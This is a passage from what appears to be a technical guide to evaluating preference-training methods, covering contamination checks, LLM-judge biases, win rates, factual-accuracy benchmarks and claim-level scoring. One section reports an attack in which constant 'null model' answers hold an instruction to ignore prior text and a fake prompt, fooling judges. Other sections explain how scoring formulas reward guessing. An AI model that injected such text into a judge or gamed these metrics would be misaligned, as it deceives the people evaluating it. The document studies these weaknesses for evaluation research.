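|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: general requests, answers from several models, GPT-4 scores | Held-out UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, code |
| Right and wrong solutions that the model wrote for GSM8K's training problems | GSM8K test problems | Held-out UltraFeedback prompts, code |

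The comparison applies every method to both datasets and runs all the tests on the resulting models. The report should include the model's scores before preference training. Without them, a reader can't tell whether methods with similar scores worked equally well or had no effect. For tests with a short correct answer, the report should show strict and flexible scores side by side.

The next step is to separate development tests from unseen tests. Researchers use development tests to make every choice, including informal ones such as which data to add, and run the unseen tests once, after all the choices are final. Lambert and colleagues did this for Tülu 3, which they trained with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. For most skills, they paired a familiar benchmark with one they did not look at during development. The table shows how many points the models gained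 between SFT and the finished version.

| Skill (development test → unseen test) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU → GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BBH → AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Maths (MATH → DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Code (HumanEval → BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
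| Instructions (IFEval → IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the gains carried over to the unseen tests, but in maths they mostly didn't. The 70B model gained 9.3 points on MATH and almost nothing on the unseen maths test. Gains in instruction following carried over better. The training data included prompts written around IFEval's 25 types of constraint, such as a set number of paragraphs, while IFEval-OOD has 52 new types. The 8B model rose from 72.8 to 82.4 on IFEval and from 17.6 to 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, so it kept about two-thirds of its gain on the new types. It's better to compare gains than raw scores here, because an unseen test may be harder.

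A comparison should include more than one model size, and preferably more than one model family, with the same kind of fine-tuning at each size. Two methods, two datasets, two sizes and three seeds make 24 final runs, plus the tuning runs. This need not be expensive with small models. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $700. If the budget allows only one large model, a sensible plan is to run the full design on small models and check the main result on the large one, without assuming that the methods will rank the same way.

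The final check is whether test items have leaked into the training data. Lambert and colleagues counted a test prompt as matched if runs of eight tokens shared with a single training example covered more than half of the prompt's tokens. They treated a training dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of any benchmark, which for GSM8K means at least 27 of the 1,319 problems. They dropped every training dataset that was contaminated with an unseen test. For development tests, they sometimes removed only the matching examples, which made up 11.3% of one maths dataset, NuminaMath-TIR.

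Matching runs of tokens can catch a maths problem in which only the numbers have changed, but it can miss a paraphrase. Searching by meaning can find paraphrases, though Lambert and colleagues had trouble telling them from different questions on the same topic. *Optimsyn* (2026) used the same toolkit with exact matching, five-token runs and a search by meaning. Combining them is a reasonable precaution if someone reads the borderline cases.

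UltraFeedback originally included prompts from TruthfulQA, so *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on Tülu 2, left out TruthfulQA scores for models trained on it. The overlap affects how far we can trust the TruthfulQA results of any study that trains on UltraFeedback, including that of Saeidi and colleagues. Cleaned copies now exist, so a paper should say which copy it used.

None of these checks covers the base model's pretraining data, which is usually not public. If all the methods start from the same base model, test examples leaked into that data will tend to raise all their scores together, and may hide differences by pushing the scores close to the maximum. A leak into the preference data is worse for a comparison, because the method that memorises the most can appear to generalise best.

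## Whether to measure factual accuracy as well as preference

A win rate measures how often a judge preferred a model's answers. It is not a reliable measure of general quality, including truth, though readers often treat it as one. Judges don't reliably prefer true answers to false ones, and other factors also sway them.

### Length, formatting and position

The best-known bias is towards long answers, and AlpacaEval 2 tries to remove it with a length-controlled win rate. A regression predicts the judge's choice from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length from the rival answer, and the difficulty of the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the prediction when the length difference is zero. For example, if a model wins 60% of its comparisons (log-odds of 0.41) and its longer answers add 0.5 to the log-odds, subtracting the length effect leaves about −0.1, or a win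 rate of 48%. The adjustment doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so it may also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more information.

Whether newer judges still favour longer answers depends on how the bias is measured. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found almost no correlation between the length difference and the verdict (at most about 0.01). *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found very different results for some of the same models. It used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash,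 −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so only the scores for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero. Still, the expanded pairs are the better test of bias, because a correlation over ordinary pairs also reflects real differences in quality.

Formatting had a larger effect. For pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type), Soumik's bias scores in favour of markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Controlling for length does not correct this bias, so a method can score higher on a benchmark by teaching a model to use markdown.

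Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. Across both orders of each pair, Qwen 3 8B chose the same position about 69% of the time in Norman and colleagues' tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%. Running every pair in both orders reveals this bias, and averaging the two results largely cancels it. Repeating a judgment in the same order doesn't reveal it, because both models gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again.

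### High scores without good answers

A model can score highly on automatic benchmarks while ignoring the prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same text every time. One got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

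Constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text imitated the format of the judge's instructions. It contained an instruction to ignore what came before, followed by a fake prompt and two empty answers. The judge apparently compared these instead of the real answers and, because they didn't differ, picked the first. This text had a raw win rate of 59.5%, which length control raised by 17 points to 76.8% because the worthless answer was short. A prefix found by random search raised the win rate further. Zheng and colleagues never used the test prompts to design the attack.

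This was a deliberate attack on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and an ordinary DPO run is very unlikely to produce anything like it. But a method that trains directly on a judge's scores could learn a milder trick. Reading a few dozen answers from each model is a quick safeguard.

Reward models have a related weakness when researchers use the same one for training and testing. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the score by about 2.5 on average, but true quality by only 1.25, because the other half of the gain is error. Testing with the same reward model would therefore show twice the real improvement. A second reward model with independent errors would give the right amount on average, but one trained on the same preference pairs may share many of the errors,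 so a model trained on different data is safer.

Preference accuracy takes little compute to measure, but it doesn't assess what the trained model writes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured how often publicly available preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most scored below 60%, partly because DPO can lower its loss a lot without correcting a ranking. If the reference policy's log-probability is 20 higher for the rejected answer and β is 0.1, the ranking flips only when the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to below 0.13. When DPO reached its lowest validation loss on a 2.8B Pythia model, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order.

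High preference accuracy doesn't guarantee good answers. Early in the Pythia model's training, its preference accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model moved further from the reference policy, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving, so tracking it would not have revealed the drop in win rate.

Some researchers still rely on preference accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared two new methods with DPO, IPO and KTO using preference accuracy, reward margin and KL divergence, without scoring any generated answers. They used 100 test pairs per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 1B on HH-RLHF, the new methods scored 66% and 65%, against 62% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, none of the five methods scored above 47% with that model, below the 50% expected from guessing. These results are weak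 evidence of which method would produce a better assistant.

### Why truth needs its own score

Norman and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that judging which answer people prefer and judging which answer is correct are different skills. They tested their judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, and on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs labeled for objective correctness. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the label.

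| Judge | Preference (MT-Bench) | Correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9 | 67.6 |

The six judges' scores are within 4 points of each other on preferences but 30 points apart on correctness. Guessing would get about half the JudgeBench pairs right, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored only about a third of the way from that level to a perfect score. Most prompts are easier than those in JudgeBench, but a win rate from such a judge is still weak evidence about accuracy.

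There is less evidence that LLM judges reward a confident tone in particular. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists this among their known biases, but gives its size only as "variable".

Preference data can pass such biases on to the trained model. In one dataset that *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) examined, an estimated 85.2% of pairs differed only in style, so DPO would have learned mostly about style from that dataset. The paper also tested models on multiple-choice questions about long texts. At the learning rate from the original DPO paper, accuracy fell sharply late in training with every loss, including DPO, IPO and KTO. Lowering the learning rate or stopping training earlier had much the same effect as removing the pairs with no factual difference. A study that measures only preference could miss such a fall in accuracy.

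In *FLAME* (2024), Lin and colleagues reported that standard alignment often made models state more falsehoods, partly because reward models favoured longer and more detailed answers. Preference training may also make models worse at noticing their mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model asked to check its own reasoning flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. DPO had also made the model more accurate, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot, but the model would still have warned users about a smaller share of them.

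### F-DPO: putting factual labels into the pairs

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tried to correct the preference pairs. In their example, a rater comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia may prefer a fluent answer that says Sydney to a bare "Canberra", and DPO will then train the model towards the false answer.

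Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination (a false or invented claim). If the preferred answer has a hallucination and the rejected one does not, F-DPO swaps them. It then changes the DPO loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w.$$

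After the swap, Δh is 0 when the labels match, and the loss is the same as DPO's. When only the rejected answer has a hallucination, Δh is 1, and the model has to separate the answers by an extra λ, which Chaduvula and colleagues set to 100.

That number is large enough that, when two answers differ factually, F-DPO keeps pushing them apart at almost full strength long after DPO would have nearly stopped. The strength of the push is proportional to one minus the sigmoid. If β is 0.1 and the log-ratios of the two answers are already 30 apart, this factor is about 0.05 for an ordinary pair but still 0.999 for a pair with a factual difference.

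Chaduvula and colleagues started from the Skywork preference dataset and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. They added answers with deliberate errors and balanced the types of pair, which left 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and they counted any answer that scored below 5 as a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations on held-out Skywork prompts and on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

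| Model | Skywork: base | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: base | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
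| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

The best-known result is the fall for Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 8.4%. Most of the improvement over DPO came from the extra margin, which alone lowered DPO's rate for this model from 30.2% to 15.0%. Swapping alone lowered it only to 28.0%.

There are good reasons to doubt that Qwen3-8B became five times as truthful. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels and also scored the test answers, so F-DPO, unlike plain DPO, was trained on labels from the model that judged it. Testing with the training reward model has the same problem. The judge's scores did correlate well with human scores on a sample of answers (0.8), so they aren't meaningless.

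Factuality scores can also reflect whether the judge finds an answer harmful. In one published example, the prompt was a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The DPO model complied and got a factuality score of 1 because the judge objected that the answer promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model partially refused and got a 9. Some of the drop in measured hallucination may therefore come from more refusals.

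The base Qwen3-8B also did surprisingly poorly on the Skywork prompts. GPT-4o-mini rated 49.2% of its answers as inadequately helpful, so much of what F-DPO fixed may have had little to do with facts. On AlpacaEval, the same model's hallucination rate rose after F-DPO training from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24.

TruthfulQA gives better evidence for F-DPO, because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers and can be scored without a judge. Qwen2.5-14B got 50.0% of 500 questions right before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. F-DPO's gain is probably too large to be due to chance. DPO's drop could be due to chance, but SFT alone lowered the score to 37.1%.

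The plain DPO results matter more than the F-DPO results for deciding what to measure. On the Skywork prompts, DPO raised the average helpfulness score of all seven models, but it also raised the hallucination rate of five. The same judge gave both scores, and plain DPO used no factual labels, so the examiner problem can't explain the difference. A study that measured only helpfulness would have reported that all seven models improved and missed the increase in hallucinations. This dataset included invented errors, so ordinary preference data may do less harm.

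### Four methods on five qualities

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO directly and scored them on five measures, including factuality. They started from a LLaMA-7B model already trained with SFT on general instructions, and trained it further on about 9,700 general preference examples and 10,800 about safety. They also tested the SFT model and best-of-16 sampling with PPO's reward model.

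For factuality and conciseness, Llama 3.1 70B compared each answer with a reference answer. The score is the win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which it rated the model's answer at least as good as the reference. Safety combines how often the model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones and a general harmlessness rating. Proactivity measures whether a refusal also offers the user something constructive, and diversity measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

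Like Kirk and colleagues, Janiak and colleagues calculated a generalisation gap for each quality:

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = \text{WTR}_{\text{ID}} - \text{WTR}_{\text{OOD}}.$$

WTR is the win-tie rate. The in-distribution (ID) test was AlpacaFarm, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests included AlpacaEval and a set of harder prompts that ask for several steps in sequence. These are the factuality results at temperature 1, in per cent:

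| Method | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaEval | Gap | Sequential | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 60.5 | 13.5 | 75.8 | −1.8 |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 13.0 | 82.9 | −7.3 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 18.8 | 75.4 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 10.3 | 85.0 | −8.5 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 12.8 | 85.8 | −6.1 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 15.5 | 81.1 | −3.4 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the methods performed similarly on the in-distribution test and that DPO and KTO best preserved factuality out of distribution. The scores support this at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, DPO's gap on AlpacaEval was 14.6 points, slightly larger than SFT's 14.1, while KTO's was still the smallest at 12.5. With 805 prompts, each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so DPO and KTO are too close to tell apart. The negative gaps may only mean that the reference answers were easier to match.

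Janiak and colleagues also define "factuality" more loosely than the word suggests, as the accuracy *and completeness* of an answer. A model passes if its answer is no worse than the reference, even if both contain errors. Counting completeness gives longer answers an advantage. On AlpacaEval at temperature 1, ranking the six methods from least to most factual gives almost the same order as ranking them from most to least concise, with only DPO and KTO changing places. It is therefore unclear whether DPO and KTO made the model more truthful or just made it say more.

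PPO's factuality ranking is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. At temperature 0.1, the main results give PPO a factuality score of 58.9% on AlpacaEval and 74.5% on the sequential prompts, but the error rates in an appendix imply 65.7% and 84.2%, which would put PPO level with KTO. The appendix also implies a conciseness score of 17.1% for PPO on AlpacaEval instead of 58.4%, so the appendix figures may come from a different, wordier PPO model. If so, this would be another case of longer answers scoring as more factual.

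The researchers also tested factual consistency in summaries of Reddit posts, using a classifier that detects unsupported claims. They calculated a gap here too, by subtracting the classifier's pass rate from a judge's win-tie rate, but that difference has no clear meaning. At temperature 0.1, the summary scores ranged only from 82.0% to 83.2%, too close to distinguish the methods.

The methods ranked differently on the other four qualities. The results below are also at temperature 1. Conciseness and diversity are from AlpacaEval, and the last two columns are from BeaverTails, a set of 700 safety prompts. Diversity runs from 0 to 1, and the other scores are in per cent.

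| Method | Conciseness | Diversity | Harmful requests answered | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.7 | 0.54 | 58.1 | 9.9 |
| PPO | 56.1 | 0.54 | 17.9 | 46.1 |
| DPO | 25.6 | 0.52 | 11.0 | 63.2 |
| KTO | 31.9 | 0.50 | 28.6 | 36.8 |
| ORPO | 44.1 | 0.56 | 41.6 | 22.7 |

DPO was the safest and most proactive on this test but by far the wordiest, while PPO had the best balance of conciseness and proactivity. A single win rate would have hidden these differences. SFT's poor safety score is weak evidence about SFT as a method, because the SFT model wasn't trained on the safety data. ORPO may also have been at a disadvantage, because it started from an SFT model and apparently kept its own SFT term. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, that arrangement did much worse than the preference term alone. Janiak and colleagues list one setting for each method and tuned only PPO's KL penalty.

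Three annotators checked the judge, each marking answers from four models to 160 prompts, for a total of 1,920 comparisons. They agreed with it on 98.4% of judgments for safety, 84.8% for proactivity, 77.6% for factuality and 63.2% for conciseness. Because factuality had only two possible labels, chance alone could produce much of that agreement. If the annotators and the judge each passed 75% of answers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. The four models whose answers the annotators marked were much larger than those in the comparison and included Llama 3.1 70B itself. Agreement between different LLM judges on factuality ranged from 60.6% to 84.1%.

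The ranking of DPO and KTO above the other methods is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test with a stricter measure of accuracy, but it isn't yet a sound basis for choosing a method.

### The case against measuring it

Preference training can change how much a model claims and whether it guesses, without adding any knowledge, which is a reason to test written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. A model that knows 70 answers out of 100 will make 30 errors if it guesses wrongly on the rest, and none if it declines those questions. Comparing only what the models know may be a waste of money, because if knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, models trained from the same starting model should all know the same things. Consistent with this, Li's models barely changed on general tests of science and common sense, whichever method trained them.

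Many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no facts to check, and scoring them for truth only adds noise. It is better to score accuracy on factual prompts alone, because a mixed set can also hide a serious problem. If a fifth of the prompts ask for facts, and a method raises the error rate on those from 10% to 20%, the error rate over the whole set rises only from 2% to 4%.

Measures of factual accuracy are noisy, as are win rates, but random noise usually hides differences between methods instead of creating them. If a judge mislabels a third of all answers at random, a true difference of 10 points between two methods shows up as 3.3 points. At a mislabelling rate of 5%, it shows up as 9. A better judge and more prompts both help.

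Bias in the measure is more dangerous, because it can favour one method. Janiak and colleagues' scores may favour long answers, while other measures favour short ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that when DPO rewards a higher share of correct claims, the model can learn to write much shorter answers, because saying less makes errors easier to avoid. To prevent this, the researchers used only pairs of answers that differed in length by 10% or less. A comparison should therefore report answer length alongside factual accuracy.

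Win rate should be the main result when a paper claims only that one loss fits preferences better than another. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. Factual accuracy depends on information the data don't contain, so a low score may come from the labels rather than the loss function. But someone choosing a model to use is affected by its errors whatever their cause, so they also need to know its factual accuracy.

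Helpfulness can't reliably stand in for accuracy, because an alignment method can improve one while worsening the other. In Chaduvula and colleagues' experiments, DPO made five models more helpful but less factual. *AMoPO* (2025) found that models with higher helpfulness scores also tended to have higher correctness scores, and suggests that raising helpfulness may be another way to improve correctness. The two probably do rise together across models of very different quality, but a comparison of alignment methods is concerned with how each method changes a given model.

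### Main result, check for harm, or neither

Factual accuracy should be a main result when a method is said to improve it, or when people will act on the answers, as in medicine, law or search. In these cases, the judge should not be the model that labelled the training data, and at least one test should have fixed answers. Researchers should also tune each method for accuracy.

In most general comparisons, it is enough to check that alignment has not reduced factual accuracy. Researchers choose the winning checkpoint by win rate, then test whether it is less accurate than the model it started from. Both results should come from the same checkpoint, because otherwise a paper can report the best win rate from one and the best accuracy from another. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) handles this well, reporting benchmark accuracy at the highest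 win rate in one table and win rate at the highest accuracy in another. Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, such as 2 points, and use enough factual prompts to detect it.

Researchers can leave out factual accuracy if the model will only write fiction, suggest names or adjust the tone of a text. Accuracy still matters for summarising and rewriting, because the result has to agree with the source. A study that doesn't measure accuracy can show that people prefer one method's answers, but not that the method is better in general.

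## How to measure factual accuracy and consistency

"Objective consistency" has no settled meaning. It can mean agreement with the world, with a source text in the prompt, or with the model's own answers when the question is reworded. "Factual consistency" also varies in meaning. In work on summarisation, it usually means agreement with a source text, but Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for agreement among a model's own statements. A paper therefore has to state what it compared the answers with.

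A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a prompt includes an article that wrongly says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. It opened in 1889, and construction began in 1887.

| What the model does | Agrees with the world? | Agrees with the source? | Agrees with itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the article and gives 1899 | No | Yes | – |
| Summarises the article and gives 1889 | Yes | No | – |
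| Without the article, answers 1887 to five wordings of the question | No | – | Yes |
| Without the article, answers 1889 to four wordings and 1887 to the fifth | Mostly | – | No |

An alignment method can also improve one kind of agreement while worsening another. For example, training a model to stick closely to the documents it is given would make it repeat the article's mistake more often.

### Short answers

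The simplest test uses questions with one short, undisputed answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions from OpenAI. One asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A language model compares each response with a reference answer and gives it one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
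- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the response doesn't give the whole reference answer but doesn't contradict it either. "I don't know" gets this grade.

Researchers can rank two models in opposite orders depending on how they combine the three grades (right, wrong and declined). For example, on 1,000 questions, Model A might get 400 right and 600 wrong, while Model B gets 200 right and 100 wrong and declines the other 700.

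| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct out of all questions) | **0.40** | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 0.40 | **0.67** |
| F-score (harmonic mean of the two above) | **0.40** | 0.31 |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −0.20 | **0.10** |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −1.40 | **−0.10** |

Accuracy alone ignores A's 600 wrong answers. Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite weakness, because a model that answers one easy question and declines 999 gets a perfect score. The F-score is a compromise, but it still favours guessing. With c correct answers, a attempts and N questions, it simplifies to

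$$F = \frac{2c}{N + a}.$$

One more attempt adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to its numerator, so it raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Model B, at 0.31, would gain from answering any question it had more than a 15.5% chance of getting right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and suggest instead giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer.

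Model A scores higher when the penalty p for a wrong answer is below 0.4, and model B scores higher when it is above 0.4. Evaluators should choose p based on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − p(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q is greater than p/(1 + p). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, and above 90% when it is 9.

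### Why accuracy encourages guessing

Most benchmarks treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and checkpoints. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is a large part of why models still state falsehoods confidently after alignment training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including IFEval and BBH, which Lambert and colleagues used to develop Tülu 3. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains an invented claim.

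Their remedy is to write the scoring rule into the prompt. They tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that handles this well should decline to answer more often as the stated penalty rises.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show why the stated rule matters. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, tested them on a cleaned-up version of the benchmark:

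| Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Correct out of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0% | 73.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 23.1% | 42.8% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is better, but perhaps only because it guesses more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the same two models on the original SimpleQA. Without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini was again slightly more accurate, but GPT-5 mini was more accurate when the prompt stated the rule. GPT-5 mini had scored lower without the rule because it declined questions, some of which it could have answered.

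Researchers can use the same technique to compare alignment methods by asking every question once with an instruction to always give a best guess and once with no instruction. If two methods tie on the first run but differ on the second, the difference is in how readily the model answers, not in how many questions it can answer correctly. Adding runs with stated penalties of 1 and 3 for wrong answers shows whether the model can adjust how readily it answers. The run without instructions is still necessary because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

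### Hedges and other grading problems

When a model hedges ("I think it was 1887"), it is safer to grade the answer it commits to, as SimpleQA does, and record the hedge separately than to count the response as a mild form of abstention. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge and hedging did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong.

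Haas and colleagues looked for hard-to-grade responses by running the original SimpleQA grader ten times on each response and reading those that got different grades. Many were approximate numbers. For a question about how many UN volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282. The original grader marked 8,333 as incorrect, but the new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The new version also treats a response that lists several candidates without choosing one as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by naming every possibility. These rules matter when comparing alignment methods because the methods change how models phrase their answers.

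Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the original questions had faulty reference answers or ambiguous wording. Haas and colleagues also found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which are too similar to count as independent tests. They removed near-duplicates, unclear questions and questions whose sources disallowed AI companies' web crawlers, and balanced the topics, leaving 1,000 questions.

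Selection for the new version of the test also favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. This keeps the test hard, but it may lower the scores of those models and related ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new version than on the old one, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The problem is smaller when every alignment method being compared starts from the same model.

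### Long answers

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single grade for the whole answer says little. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model splits the answer into short statements that can each be true or false.
2. **Find evidence.** A program looks up each claim in a fixed collection, such as Wikipedia, or searches the web.
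3. **Give a verdict.** Another model call decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. **Calculate a score** from the number of supported claims and the total.

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all follow this outline but count different claims, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes. FActScore splits an answer into "atomic facts", or single pieces of information, and its extraction step works only for biographies. SAFE covers other topics. It rewrites claims with vague references, such as "she shared the first", so that someone could look them up, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's designers argued that this relevance filter also removed many claims worth checking, so VeriScore omits it. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret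 each one.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Biographies | General | General |
| Claims it counts | All atomic facts | Relevant claims | Verifiable claims, relevant or not |
| Usual evidence | Wikipedia | Web search | Web search |
| Usual score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

A model asked which Nobel Prizes Marie Curie won might answer, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes. She shared the first with her husband, and her story still inspires people." FActScore would probably extract five claims, including the one about inspiring people, which a search can't confirm or refute. SAFE would probably drop her birthplace and birth year as irrelevant. VeriScore would keep those two and drop the claim about inspiring people. The answer could therefore get a precision of 0.8 from one method and 1.0 from another, although every checkable claim in it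 is true.

### Precision and F1@K

Claim precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. With S supported claims out of T, it is S/T. On its own it favours answers that say very little, so many studies combine it with a form of recall. Nobody can list every true statement that an answer might have contained, so recall is measured against a target of K supported claims:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

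When K is 20, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.60, so its F1@20 is 0.48. An answer with 3 supported claims out of 4 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.15, so its F1@20 is 0.25. The longer answer scores higher on F1@20 despite its 18 unsupported claims and much lower precision.

The choice of K can reverse the order. If K is 5, the long answer scores 0.57 and the short one 0.67. Some studies set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding another model can change every model's scores. It is better to fix K before training, based on how much detail a useful answer needs.

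F1@K has the same loophole as SimpleQA's F-score. Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the long answer above, adding a claim with a 25% chance of being supported would raise the expected score. A method that trains directly on F1@K could teach a model to include such guesses.

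True but irrelevant claims also raise the score. If the long answer gains ten well-known but irrelevant facts, it has 22 supported claims out of 40, and its F1@20 rises from 0.48 to 0.71. A separate relevance check can remove these claims, but it also makes errors, so it helps to report the score with and without the check.

A true claim about an obscure person will be marked unsupported if the search finds nothing, and a false claim may be marked supported if many websites repeat it. Precision scores aren't directly comparable between studies that use different evidence. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source or the judge affected scores more than changing the training method did.

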